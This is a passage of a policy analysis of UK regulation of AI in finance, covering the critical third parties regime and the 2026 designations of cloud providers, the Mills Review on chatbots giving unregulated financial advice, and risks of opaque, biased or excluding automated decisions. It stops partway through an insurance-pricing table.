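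Parliament dealt with this gap in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. As HM Treasury (2024) explained in its policy on designation, the Act lets the Treasury designate a supplier as critical. It also lets the Bank and the FCA set and enforce rules for that supplier, gather information and carry out investigations. The regulators' final rules, published on 12 November 2024, took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties*. At first they applied to no suppliers, because a supplier has to follow them only after HM Treasury has designated it.

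Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* set out the early stages of a designation, and James Fairburn, a Treasury official, described the rest to the MPs:

1. A regulator normally recommends a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, or confidence in it.
2. If HM Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the company. This starts a three-month stage, and the company can make formal representations before any decision.
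3. HM Treasury consults the regulators and considers the evidence.
4. If it decides to go ahead, it tells the company which of its services the regime will cover, then lays regulations before Parliament. The public learns the company's name only at this point.
5. The Bank and the FCA begin to oversee those services together.

In the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the regulators stressed that they oversee only the resilience of the services a designated technology company provides to UK financial firms. Designation does not make the company a regulated financial firm, and the regulators do not oversee Amazon's online shop, for example.

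Within those limits, a designated company must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* likened to the high-level principles for financial firms. The practical duties are more demanding. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, the regulators can make the company test itself against disaster scenarios, assess its own compliance and undergo reviews by outside experts. It may also have to report incidents in stages to the regulators and the affected firms. Rigby told the MPs that the regulators could impose conditions on a company's services and publicly censure it.

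### The Amazon outage

On 17 September 2025, before anything had gone wrong, Hillier wrote on behalf of the Treasury Committee to Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and asked each how designation under the regime would affect it. Bobby Dean later told Rigby that Amazon and Google had replied that they expected HM Treasury to designate them.

The Committee received Amazon's reply on 9 October. Eleven days later, Amazon's cloud business had a major outage. Gerace (2025) reported in *UK govt pressed on safeguards for financial firms after Amazon server outage* that it disrupted more than 1,000 companies worldwide, including Lloyds, Halifax and the Bank of Scotland. All three belong to Lloyds Banking Group, so one group's dependence on a single supplier caused trouble for customers of three high-street banks. Wiles reports in *Treasury responds to criticism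 over delays in designating critical third parties* that the outage also affected the London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the website of HMRC, the tax authority.

Amazon blamed the outage on a problem with its configuration of the domain name system, which computers use to look up one another's addresses on the internet. In Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services Debate* (2025), a minister told the Lords the day after the outage that there was no evidence of malicious activity. A configuration problem at one supplier could therefore stop people in Britain from reaching their bank accounts, even without an attack.

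Hillier wrote to Rigby during the outage. Vixio's *MPs Press UK Treasury On Delays To Critical Third Parties Regime* quotes the letter, which named Lloyds Banking Group among the firms affected. According to Computer Weekly (2025), Hillier asked why the Treasury had not designated Amazon's cloud business, which it had been able to do since January. In a reply the Committee had published by 4 November, Rigby confirmed that the Treasury had not yet designated any company.

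On 4 November, Dame Harriett Baldwin asked Rigby in person whether HM Treasury was assessing any companies for designation and whether the regulators had recommended any. Rigby said that naming companies was commercially and market sensitive, and Fairburn would not comment on the process until after the first designation. Baldwin then asked whether they expected any designations "by this time next year". Rigby replied, "The short answer is yes, I suspect that there will be." According to Wiles, the government had never given a date before.

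Speakers at the hearing also disagreed about whether the Treasury could start a designation itself. Fairburn agreed with Baldwin that it could not and had to wait for the regulators. Hillier later said that nothing in the Act prevented it, as long as the Treasury consulted. Fairburn answered, "We should check." Gerace (2025), in *UK finance ministry puzzles lawmakers over workings of critical third parties law*, covered the accusation that the minister and her officials had misstated their own legislation. Hillier appears to have been right, since the regulators wrote in July 2026 that the Treasury's decisions are "generally" based on their recommendations, which allows for exceptions.

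The regulators might have been partly responsible for the delay if the Treasury had to wait for their recommendation, but not if it could start the process itself. Fairburn would not say whether they had recommended any suppliers, so outsiders still cannot tell how much of the delay was theirs. The MPs were right that the Treasury was responsible for using the power, though it may not have been the only cause of the delay.

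### The case for taking longer

HM Treasury had still not designated any suppliers when the Committee published the April responses. Breeden reported that preparations were "advancing" and that Treasury officials were gathering evidence to support a decision. The Financial Policy Committee would continue to monitor the regime, but Breeden did not say whether it would use its power of recommendation, as the MPs had suggested. She did confirm that HM Treasury could designate an AI supplier if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability.

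Rigby's point about market sensitivity justifies keeping the names private. If the Treasury had announced that it was assessing a company, investors and customers might have taken this as a warning about its reliability. But market sensitivity does not explain why the private work took so long.

The need for evidence is a better reason, because a large cloud company sells many services and only some of them matter to the financial system as a whole. HM Treasury has to work out which ones, and Fairburn said it benefits from the regulators' expert advice. The Treasury also has to listen to the company's objections. A hasty decision could burden services whose failure would hardly matter, or miss ones that are essential.

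Dean replied that public figures on the cloud market made the most important suppliers "strikingly obvious". Dean argued that the government had created the regime because it expected to need it, and should not have needed an outage as a reminder. Amazon and Google were already expecting designation. Dean's reply seems strong for the largest cloud companies but weaker for smaller or more specialised suppliers, because the Treasury may need to investigate them for some time before it can tell how critical they are.

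The timing also supports Dean. If HM Treasury had begun its six-month process when the rules took effect, it could have made the first designations around July 2025, three months before the outage, but it made them a year later than that. MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year* noted that the first anniversary was approaching with no designations, despite warnings from lawmakers. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* reported that the EU had already designated 19 technology suppliers under its equivalent regime by the time the UK named its first four.

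Earlier designation would probably not have prevented the outage, since financial regulators are unlikely to spot a wrong setting in a supplier's address system. It might have helped with the response, because Amazon would have had a duty to keep the regulators and affected firms informed, and might already have rehearsed a similar failure with them. HMRC would have gained nothing directly. Catherine McCloskey, another Treasury official, told Dean that the regime covers only services to financial firms.

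The remaining argument for caution is that financial firms should check their own suppliers. If the government designates a supplier as critical and regulators start to oversee it, a bank may assume it no longer needs to check the supplier itself. Rachel Blake, who had replaced Rigby as minister by July 2026, tried to prevent this in a letter to Hillier, extracts of which appear in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). She wrote that designation implies no judgement on the "quality, security or reliability" of a company's services and does not reduce firms' responsibilities.

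This risk is a good reason to explain designation clearly, but not to delay it. The 20 banks with the same backup plan had all done what their supervisors asked. Only someone who could see all the plans together, or ask the second cloud company how much spare capacity it had, would have found the problem.

### The designations of July and November 2026

HM Treasury announced the first four designations on 10 July 2026, in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, and they took effect three days later. Blake, who made the announcement, had sat on the Treasury Committee during its AI inquiry. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) described the designations as part of a rolling programme. Five more followed on 17 November. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three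 more firms as critical third parties* (2026) put the total at nine, and no later round appears to have followed by early December.

| Announced | Company | What it is known for in finance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Amazon Web Services EMEA | Cloud computing |
| 10 July | Google Cloud EMEA | Cloud computing |
| 10 July | Microsoft Ireland Operations | Cloud computing and office software |
| 10 July | Oracle Corporation UK | Databases and cloud computing |
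| 17 November | BlackRock Financial Management | Aladdin, a platform for managing investments |
| 17 November | Bloomberg | Market data and news |
| 17 November | Bottomline Technologies | Payment software |
| 17 November | Broadridge Financial Solutions | Processing trades and investor communications |
| 17 November | Form3 UK | Payment processing |

HM Treasury therefore met Rigby's expectation with more than three months to spare, and it also met the MPs' deadline for the major cloud providers. FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026), which covered the first four designations, mentioned the January report.

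The MPs' share of the credit is harder to judge. Rigby gave the forecast 11 weeks before they published the January report. If the process took the usual six months, the Treasury must also have written to the four companies by about January 2026, so the report is very unlikely to have started the process. Hillier's letter during the outage and the questions two weeks later are more likely to have made a difference. They at least led the government to commit to a date.

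The companies did not publicly oppose the regime. Amazon said it supported the authorities' objectives, and Google Cloud was confident that the regime could improve resilience if the authorities implemented it well. Bloomberg's European director, Constantin Cotzias, told Wraight that "a coherent global approach will be key", a fair concern for a company that may have to satisfy similar regimes in several places. The UK regulators have signed an agreement to coordinate their oversight with the EU's.

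The MPs had asked for AI providers to be designated as well as cloud providers, but the result for AI providers is much less clear. Of the six companies Hillier wrote to in September 2025, HM Treasury has designated parts of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. None of the nine designated companies is mainly an AI developer.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to AI models through their cloud businesses, including models that other companies developed. If those services fall within the designations, the regulators can already ask how a bank would cope without them. But the regime covers only the services that HM Treasury has specified for each company, and neither the Treasury nor the regulators said in their July announcements whether those services included AI models.

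HM Treasury could also argue that no AI developer meets the legal test yet. In the regulators' latest survey, firms used AI agents mostly for office work and writing code. If a popular AI model went offline for a day, many bank employees would work more slowly, but customers could still pay their bills. A similar outage at a large cloud company could stop those payments.

This defence would be sound today, but may not be for long. A designation takes about six months, so the Treasury would need to begin assessing an AI developer well before it became critical, while the evidence was still incomplete. If the Treasury waits until dependence on a developer is as obvious as it was with Amazon, it will repeat the delay that the MPs complained about. The Treasury keeps its assessments private, so it may already have begun one. But both Blake and the Treasury's November announcement indicated that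 the number of designations would stay small.

### What the Mills Review adds

Mills published his review four days before HM Treasury announced the first designations, so any advice on their timing would have been out of date within a week. His analysis is more useful on what a regime for AI suppliers would have to address, because he looks beyond outages.

He warns that firms could come to share models and datasets as well as data centres. A change to a widely used model could then quickly affect many firms, even if nothing had broken down.

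Suppose 30 insurers use the same AI model to summarise claims for their staff. The developer releases an update that makes the summaries shorter and clearer, but they more often leave out a customer's existing medical condition. The service never goes offline, and every insurer is pleased because staff get through claims faster. But some customers with complicated illnesses receive less than they should. People might not notice this for months, whereas they notice a cloud outage within minutes.

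The Critical Third Parties Regime would probably not catch such a problem. Breeden described its purpose as managing risks from a "failure in, or disruption to" a supplier's services. A worse summary could arguably count as a failure, but the regime's scenario tests and incident reports seem better suited to services that stop working than to ones that keep running but produce errors.

Mills also treats dependence as a question of market power. He expects AI to make firms rely heavily on suppliers that control part of their core operations. He worries that costs will rise, that switching will be difficult and that smaller firms may not get advanced AI on fair terms. Designation would do little about these problems. If an AI supplier doubled its prices, a small building society might have to pay them or lose a tool that its larger rivals could still afford, even if the supplier's service was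 resilient.

The review also suggests that the FCA ask the government for wider powers over critical suppliers, as its current ones cover only systemic issues. An extension could help in the case of the 30 insurers, where the harm to customers is serious but probably does not threaten the financial system. At present, the FCA would have to work through the insurers, each of which might know little about the update. With wider powers, it might be able to question the developer directly.

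It would make sense to see what the regulators learn from overseeing Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle before widening their powers. By early December they had been overseeing these first four suppliers for less than five months, and nobody yet knows how well they can challenge companies with far more technical expertise. Wider powers would also bring in more suppliers and more kinds of problem, which would be hard to reconcile with the government's plan for a small regime. In the meantime, the FCA could start collecting examples of harm that the present powers do not reach, since it would need them to persuade the government.

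## Chatbots that give financial advice without being regulated

Some companies that supply AI to banks also offer it directly to the public, and many people now ask it about money. The Treasury Committee heard that tools such as ChatGPT could give misleading financial advice. Its January report listed this as a risk but made no recommendation about it. Mills addressed it in the first of his seven recommendations.

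The MPs' omission is a little surprising, because HM Treasury decides which activities need FCA authorisation, and the MPs were already criticising the Treasury for being slow to use a different power. But their inquiry was mainly about how financial firms used AI. Mills could also draw on a large consumer survey and on reports from debt advisers whose clients had asked a chatbot first.

### Where the FCA's authority stops

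Whether a company falls within the regulatory perimeter depends on what it does, not on what kind of company it is. Mills explains that a firm needs FCA authorisation if it carries out a specified activity, such as giving advice, in relation to a specified product, such as a pension, and does so "by way of business". He takes that phrase to mean continuously and for commercial purposes. A man who tells his sister where to invest her savings needs no authorisation, but he would probably need it if he regularly charged his colleagues £100 each for the same service.

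The most important distinction for chatbots is between advice and guidance. Regulated advice is a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, as when an adviser looks at a client's finances and tells her how to take money out of her pension. Guidance gives people information or narrows their options, but does not recommend what a particular person should do. A web page that explains the ways to take money out of a pension is guidance.

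Targeted support is a newer service that falls between the two. A regulated firm can recommend something designed for a group of customers with similar characteristics, to help them decide about pensions and investments. Because the firm does not have to study each customer's finances in full, it can help far more people than an adviser can.

General-purpose AI tools fit these categories badly. In a single conversation, a chatbot can explain what a pension is, narrow the options and tell the user which one to pick. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, but says a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it. So two products could run on the same AI model and give the same answer, yet only one would need authorisation.

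At least one lawyer thinks the FCA has this wrong. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026) wrote that the FCA's position "deserves serious scrutiny", though he accepted that there were real legal complications. An AI company that charges a monthly subscription is clearly acting commercially and continuously, but it could argue that it sells a general tool and that the user brought up pensions. Mills wants legal experts to examine how the "by way of business" test applies to such tools, so he does not seem to think the answer is obvious either.

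### One pension question, three answers

Suppose a woman of 58 earns £30,000 a year and has £80,000 in a private pension. She needs £20,000 for a new roof and asks how to take it out. If she moves the whole pension into drawdown, she can take a quarter of it, £20,000, tax-free and leave the rest invested. If she instead withdraws £20,000 as a one-off lump sum, only a quarter of it is tax-free. The other £15,000 counts as income, and she pays £3,000 in tax on it.

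An authorised adviser, whom she would have to pay, would ask about her savings, debts, health and retirement plans before recommending anything. The adviser might suggest drawdown or notice that she has enough in a savings account to leave the pension alone.

A bank that offers targeted support could tell her what it suggests for people over 55 who want one lump sum and intend to keep working, which is probably to take the tax-free part and leave the rest invested. The suggestion is sensible for most of them, but the bank may not know about her savings account.

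A general-purpose AI tool might give her an answer as good as the adviser's and warn her about the £3,000. Or it might tell her that "25% is tax-free" without explaining that this depends on how she takes the money, which she would then find out from her payment slip.

| | Authorised adviser | Bank offering targeted support | General-purpose AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she gets | A recommendation for her | A suggestion for people like her | An answer that may be as personal as the adviser's |
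| Main rules | The advice must suit her, and the Consumer Duty applies | The suggestion must suit the group, and the Consumer Duty applies | General consumer law, but not the FCA's rules on advice |
| If the answer is wrong | She can complain to the adviser, then to the Financial Ombudsman Service | She can complain to the bank, then to the Financial Ombudsman Service | She can complain to the AI company, but has no formal route after that |

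The Ombudsman is free for customers and can order a firm to pay compensation. A customer would have a strong case against an adviser who cost her £3,000 by overlooking tax. She would find it harder to win a case against a bank if its suggestion was right for most of the group it was meant for and wrong only for her.

She has no equivalent route if the AI tool made the mistake. Mills notes that consumer protection law may provide redress in some cases. But he also cites a 2025 Law Commission paper, which found that how well that law works can depend on the context and that it may need reform. In practice, few people would sue a large technology company over £3,000.

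A customer who gets a wrong answer from an AI model would be in a better position if her bank had put that model in its own app, because she could then complain to the bank.

### What people believe about their protection

Many people do not know how little protection they have when they use a general-purpose AI tool. For the Mills Review, Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 people from an online panel of bank account holders, a group that includes 98% of UK adults. It set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing and internet ability so that the sample would resemble the population.

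Only 40% of survey respondents correctly said that there was no formal route to redress if something went wrong after someone used a general-purpose AI service for financial advice. The other 60% either did not know or believed that protections existed. Mills does not say how many were in each group, although the difference matters because people who wrongly feel safe have less reason to be careful than people who are unsure. In the FCA's focus groups, many participants assumed that safeguards were already in place.

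Mills writes in his summary that around 26% of people trust general-purpose tools for financial advice. That figure is the share who agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, while 36% disagreed. Among people who already used AI in financial services, 57% agreed.

Among people who use AI, 75% trusted it to explain things clearly and 71% to give useful guidance, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information.

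People mostly use AI to explain, summarise and compare, although 20% of respondents were open to AI that acts alone. Of those who do at least one thing to manage their money, 16% use AI to help. The share is higher among people reviewing investments (20%) or managing debt (17%) than among those dealing with bills and subscriptions (7%), so people use AI more for tasks where a wrong answer could cost them more.

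One in five people who use AI for their finances said they had uploaded personal data or documents, such as bank statements. This probably gets them better answers, but it also makes the answers more like regulated advice, because the tool is responding to their individual circumstances.

Only about 9% of consumers receive traditional regulated advice, according to the FCA's 2024 survey, so for most people an adviser is not a realistic alternative to a chatbot. The 16% who use AI are about 15% of all consumers, so more people may now ask AI about their money than see an adviser. The comparison is rough, because the AI figure includes people who ask a chatbot to explain a bill, while the adviser figure counts only regulated advice.

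Young investors appear to use AI much more. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. According to EconoTimes, about 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI to help them invest, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) gives a figure of 40% for young investors who thought chatbots were regulated, perhaps because it covers a slightly different group.

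### What Mills recommended

Mills recommends that the FCA consider a review of how people use general-purpose AI tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. The review would examine the risk of harm, the effects on competition, and how the existing rules on advice, arranging deals and financial promotions apply to a conversation with a chatbot. The FCA would then decide between three outcomes:

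- changing its guidance
- recommending that the government change the perimeter
- keeping the current approach

Mills is therefore asking the FCA to consider whether these tools need regulation, but he has not proposed that it start regulating them. Some summaries made the plan sound more settled than it was. A&O Shearman told clients that the FCA would review the regulatory perimeter within three to six months, although the decision belonged to the FCA's Board and Executive. Jonathan Herbst of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright described the plan better when he said in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* that Mills was "not proposing an immediate crackdown on Big Tech".

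Mills is particularly concerned about how AI companies may make money. Suppose a pension company paid a chatbot's developer £50 for every customer the chatbot sent it. The developer would have a reason to favour that company's pensions, and its business would start to look like a broker's. Mills had not seen technology firms trying to make financial services a core business, but he wants the FCA to watch for referral fees and paid placement because these could become established outside the regulatory perimeter before the rules are updated.

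For the longer term, Mills suggests that the FCA seek stronger powers, including wider powers over critical suppliers. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) stressed that he recommended this instead of immediately extending the regulatory perimeter. Two of the powers would come from existing laws.

The Designated Activities Regime, which Parliament created in 2023, offers a lighter alternative to full authorisation. HM Treasury designates an activity, and the FCA can then make rules for anyone who carries it out. For example, if HM Treasury designated the use of AI tools to recommend particular pensions, the FCA might require a clear statement about redress or ban payments for recommendations. Unlike with an adviser, it would not have to vet the AI company's managers and finances first. Mills wants the FCA to have direct powers under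 the regime, so it would presumably no longer have to wait for HM Treasury to designate each activity.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans businesses in general from unfair commercial practices, such as misleading customers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide whether a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without going to court. Mills suggests giving the FCA and other sector regulators direct powers under the Act too. These would be most useful against an AI company that made false claims about what its tool could do, and probably less useful when an honestly described tool gave one customer a wrong answer.

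Neither change alone would let the woman with the new roof take her case to the Ombudsman. Mills's proposals would do more to help regulators influence AI companies than to help customers recover their losses.

### Protection, fairness and cheap help

The main argument for regulating these chatbots is that people rely on them for decisions about pensions and debt, where mistakes are expensive and sometimes permanent. If customers cannot tell whether an answer is right, and nobody has to compensate them when it is wrong, the AI company has less reason than an adviser to get it right.

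Regulated firms also complain of unequal treatment. They told Mills that the rules stop them from giving the personal help that unregulated AI platforms can offer. Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and financial advisers, told International Adviser that a review of the perimeter could help in "maintaining a level playing field". These firms have a commercial interest in restricting their competitors, but their complaint is reasonable, because consumers may get their most personal free answers from the companies that owe them the least if those answers are wrong.

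However, regulation could take away the only help many people have. Financial questions are a small part of a general-purpose chatbot's use, so a company might prefer to make its chatbot refuse them rather than apply for authorisation. Wealthy customers would still have their advisers, but most other people would go back to searching the web, asking relatives or doing nothing.

A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to settle without evidence. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their pensions. It helps 900 of them save £100 each, costs 20 of them £3,000 each, and makes no difference to the other 80. The group ends up £30,000 better off than if the chatbot had refused to answer, though the 20 are not compensated for their losses. If 40 people lost £3,000 each instead, and the 900 still saved £100 each, the group would be £30,000 worse off. Nobody has published figures like these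 for real chatbots, and Mills's study would be a good opportunity to collect some.

Greg Davies of Oxford Risk doubted that the benefits would be so large, telling International Adviser that "giving everyone a plausible-sounding chatbot" would not close the advice gap and that AI improves results only if it is built around a real understanding of the client. If he is right, people would lose less from restrictions on these chatbots than one might expect from the number of users.

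The FCA could also make competition fairer by loosening the rules for regulated firms. Mills suggests that if AI becomes more capable and makes fewer mistakes, the FCA could rethink targeted support so that firms can use AI to give more individual help. This seems the more promising approach, since customers would get personal answers and keep their right to complain. The industry would probably welcome it. Investment Week's *FCA’s AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026) reported that wealth and advice businesses particularly liked the parts of the review about cheaper advice and new forms of guidance. But looser rules would not protect people who keep asking ChatGPT because it is already on their phone.

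### The position in December 2026

The FCA does not appear to have published a perimeter study by early December, and it is unclear whether it had begun one. *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (Hughes, 2026) reported on 2 September that peers had challenged the FCA over whether to bring platforms such as ChatGPT within its remit. Eight days later, *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the FCA was still considering a review.

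Mills was not entirely clear about the timing. In one passage he asks the FCA to consider conducting the study within three to six months, and in another he recommends finishing it in that time. If the FCA had not started by December, it was very unlikely to complete a serious study by the January deadline.

In her speech on 19 October, Rusu said the FCA was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes. It is unclear which one it left out. Rusu also asked providers of general-purpose AI tools to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial information and advice. The FCA set no deadline, and given its own view of what it regulates, it has little power to require the disclaimers.

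Disclaimers would cost little and would keep the help available. They would probably achieve more by warning about redress than about accuracy. Most AI users already think the tools may sometimes mislead them, but 60% of consumers did not know that they would have no formal route to redress. A warning might persuade the woman with the new roof to check the tax with her pension provider before withdrawing anything, but if she ignored it, she would still lose £3,000.

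Three days after the speech, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that the regulator would not advocate a change in the law on AI despite the risks, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). This fits the FCA's general policy of not adding rules for AI. If Woodroffe's statement covers the regulatory perimeter, the FCA has ruled out one of Mills's three outcomes before publishing the evidence meant to inform the choice. It could still issue guidance, which Mills thought could provide early clarity without new legislation.

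Mills's approach partly resembles the policy that the MPs criticised. He wants the FCA to step in when it has evidence of harm to consumers, distortion of the market or firms exploiting gaps in the rules. But he also wants it to look actively for that evidence and prepare its powers in advance, which goes beyond monitoring. So far, the FCA's most visible action on general-purpose chatbots has been to request disclaimers.

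Coverage of Rusu's speech does not mention any AI company agreeing to that request. HM Treasury does not appear to have responded publicly to Mills's recommendation.

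## Unexplained decisions, exclusion and fraud

Besides chatbots that mislead customers, the MPs' January report listed three other ways AI could harm them. Lenders and insurers might be unable to explain their decisions, more finely tailored products might exclude the most disadvantaged people, and criminals might commit more fraud. The MPs made no specific recommendation on any of these. Their general request for guidance on consumer protection would address some parts of these problems much better than others.

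| Risk | What guidance could settle | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained decisions | What a firm should tell a customer when it refuses them | How to see inside a model that its own developers do not fully understand |
| Exclusion | How a firm should test for bias | Who should pay for customers who are expensive to insure |
| Fraud | How a bank should check suspicious payments | What criminals, phone companies and social media platforms do |

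The authorities' general response was that existing rules apply. In a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Banks*, the government said using AI "does not absolve firms from their regulatory responsibilities". That is true, but it does not help customers who cannot tell that a firm has treated them badly.

### Explaining a refusal

Three academics discussed these risks with the Treasury Committee on 24 June 2025. Rachel Blake cited survey figures showing that 46% of firms only partly understood the AI they used. Sandra Wachter said that even the people who build these systems do not fully understand them. She wanted more investment in tools that explain a model's answers. She also thought it was a political decision whether firms should use opaque models in high-risk areas at all, especially if a simpler model would work as well.

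Blake pressed her on counterfactual explanations, which tell a customer what would have changed the result. In Wachter's example, an applicant who earns £40,000 learns that the bank would have offered the loan if they had earned £50,000. A lender can produce one without looking inside the model, by changing details of the application and rerunning the model until the result changes.

This would have helped the care worker whose lender refused her because of a previous tenant's debt. She would have learned that she could have had the loan without that debt, which she would have known at once was not hers. But a counterfactual does not show whether the rule behind a decision is fair. Several different changes may also each be enough to reverse a refusal. If either a higher income or a different postcode would have been enough, a lender might prefer to mention only the income.

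Blake said that Google, IBM, Accenture and Microsoft had adopted the method and asked what was holding others back, but Wachter was not sure. Galina Andreeva, who studies credit risk, did not want to prescribe one method for everyone. She told the Treasury Committee that independent teams already test lenders' credit models thoroughly, and that firms could test newer AI in the same way. Such testing should catch some bad models, but refused applicants would learn nothing from it about their own cases.

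Neil Lawrence thought the black box idea was "a little overdone", because a system can surprise people even when they understand all its parts. If a driverless car could never hit anything, he suggested, a child could put a cardboard box around it and walk off with it, because the car would keep moving to avoid touching the box. His more serious example was the Horizon scandal, in which sub-postmasters suffered because of faulty Post Office software. He said the people who managed the system had not been properly held responsible.

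Mills separates explainability from intelligibility. A model is explainable if experts can work out how it reached an answer, and intelligible if the person affected can understand the answer and knows what to do about it. He says that firms need good records and that customers need a clear way to complain. But he mainly describes the risk of unexplained decisions, and his recommendations on it are general. He wants the FCA to clarify how existing rules apply and to use its AI Lab to study whether newer models are easier to explain. None of his seven recommendations would require a lender to tell applicants why it refused them.

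### The code on automated decisions

The authorities' most specific answer was a joint code on automated decisions, which the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, announced in June 2025. Regulators have good reason to work together. Lawrence told the Treasury Committee that insurers had complained that the ICO told them not to use personal data in marketing, while the competition regulator told them to show vulnerable customers the products meant for them.

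The Information Commissioner, not the FCA, is legally required to write the code. According to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*, the regulations that require it took effect on 12 May 2026. They cover AI and automated decisions generally, so the code will not be specific to finance.

Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026) summarises a letter in which the minister, Ian Murray, described the code as non-binding. However, in *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the final version into account in relevant cases. A lender could depart from the code, but would probably need a good reason if a customer sued.

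Meanwhile, Parliament had relaxed the law on automated decisions. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the old law prohibited wholly automated decisions with legal or other significant effects, with narrow exceptions. Since 5 February 2026, the law has allowed more of these decisions, provided that organisations apply safeguards. Firms gained this freedom before they had the code meant to guide them.

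The ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions in March. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* lists credit scoring and fraud detection among their common uses. Under the draft, firms would have to tell people about "the specific aspects of their case that influenced" a decision, as quoted in Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. Firms could not just repeat a general privacy notice. A counterfactual explanation might well satisfy this requirement, so the draft comes closer to what Wachter wanted than anything in the Mills Review.

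The draft has two weaknesses for customers of banks and insurers. It covers only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, which probably include a refused mortgage but may not include a slightly higher insurance quote. Its restrictions also stop applying if a person is properly involved in the decision. According to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*, many recruiters claimed to have human review that was actually superficial or inconsistent. A lender whose staff confirm almost every automated refusal could make the same claim.

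People also need to know that AI was involved in a decision before they can question its role. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. The report was not specifically about finance, but its warning is relevant to banking because an applicant who thinks a bank employee turned her down is unlikely to ask how the software reached its answer.

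As of early December 2026, 18 months after the announcement, the ICO does not appear to have published the code. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* had expected it during the year. In October the ICO was still asking for evidence on AI agents to use in the code, with a deadline of 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) included an article on what to expect from the code.

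### Bias that firms cannot measure

Yuan Yang asked the academics for examples of AI discriminating in practice. Wachter told the Treasury Committee that AI learns from past decisions and repeats their patterns, such as a bank lending less often to women than to men, whatever the reason for them. She said AI had also made redlining (refusing service to certain neighbourhoods) more common, because it can infer a person's ethnicity indirectly. She would assume that a firm's data is biased until the firm proves otherwise.

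AI may also disadvantage groups that equality law does not protect. Wachter gave the example of dog owners. Most London landlords do not allow pets, so a Londoner with a dog is more likely to own a home. A model could learn to favour dog owners without anyone realising that it was favouring the wealthy.

Andreeva agreed that models reflect the inequality in their data, but said the problem was much more complicated than most people realise. Banks are so afraid of being accused of discrimination that they have stopped collecting most kinds of sensitive data. They know customers' age and gender, but not other protected characteristics, such as ethnicity, so a bank cannot easily check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. This is a reason to be cautious about any finding of "no evidence" of bias, including the FCA research on insurance that David Geale cited to the MPs.

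Andreeva suggested creating a shared dataset that includes these characteristics, so that lenders could test their models on it without asking their own customers awkward questions. The FCA could then compare the results.

Even with the data, firms would need to know what counts as fair. Andreeva said there were about 20 measures of fairness besides equal acceptance rates, and they can conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 80 of the men and 60 of the women would repay. A lender with perfect foresight would accept everyone who would repay and nobody else, but its acceptance rates would be unequal. To equalise the rates at 70 from each group, it would have to refuse 10 men who would repay and lend to 10 women who would not.

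Andreeva asked for guidance on what firms can and cannot do, which the MPs' general recommendation could have covered. Wachter wanted to go further and make bias testing mandatory. Her own test compares a group's share of refusals with its share of acceptances among people who are alike in relevant ways, such as income. She told the Treasury Committee that a Dutch organisation had used it to expose discrimination in student financial aid, and that the education minister had apologised. A well-meaning firm could easily choose a test that does not comply with UK and European law. Wachter warned that two-thirds of the most common tests do not, mainly because they come from the United States.

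Mills agrees that bias becomes harder to manage as firms use more data and more complex models. He says firms must be able to tell accurate pricing from discrimination, but he does not recommend a specific test for this or a solution to missing data.

### When accurate prices shut people out

John Glen was more worried about insurance models that predict accurately. Insurance pools risk, with everyone paying premiums to cover the few who have to claim. If an insurer can predict who will claim, it can charge those people more from the start.

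Suppose an insurer covers 100 drivers of the same age in one town. It cannot tell their risks apart, so it charges each £500, just enough to cover the claims. The insurer then learns from a new AI model that the five who drive home from night shifts are much more likely to crash.

| | 95 other drivers | 5 night-shift drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per driver | £400 | £2,400 | £50,000 |
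| Price if they share the risk | £500 | £500 | £50,000 |
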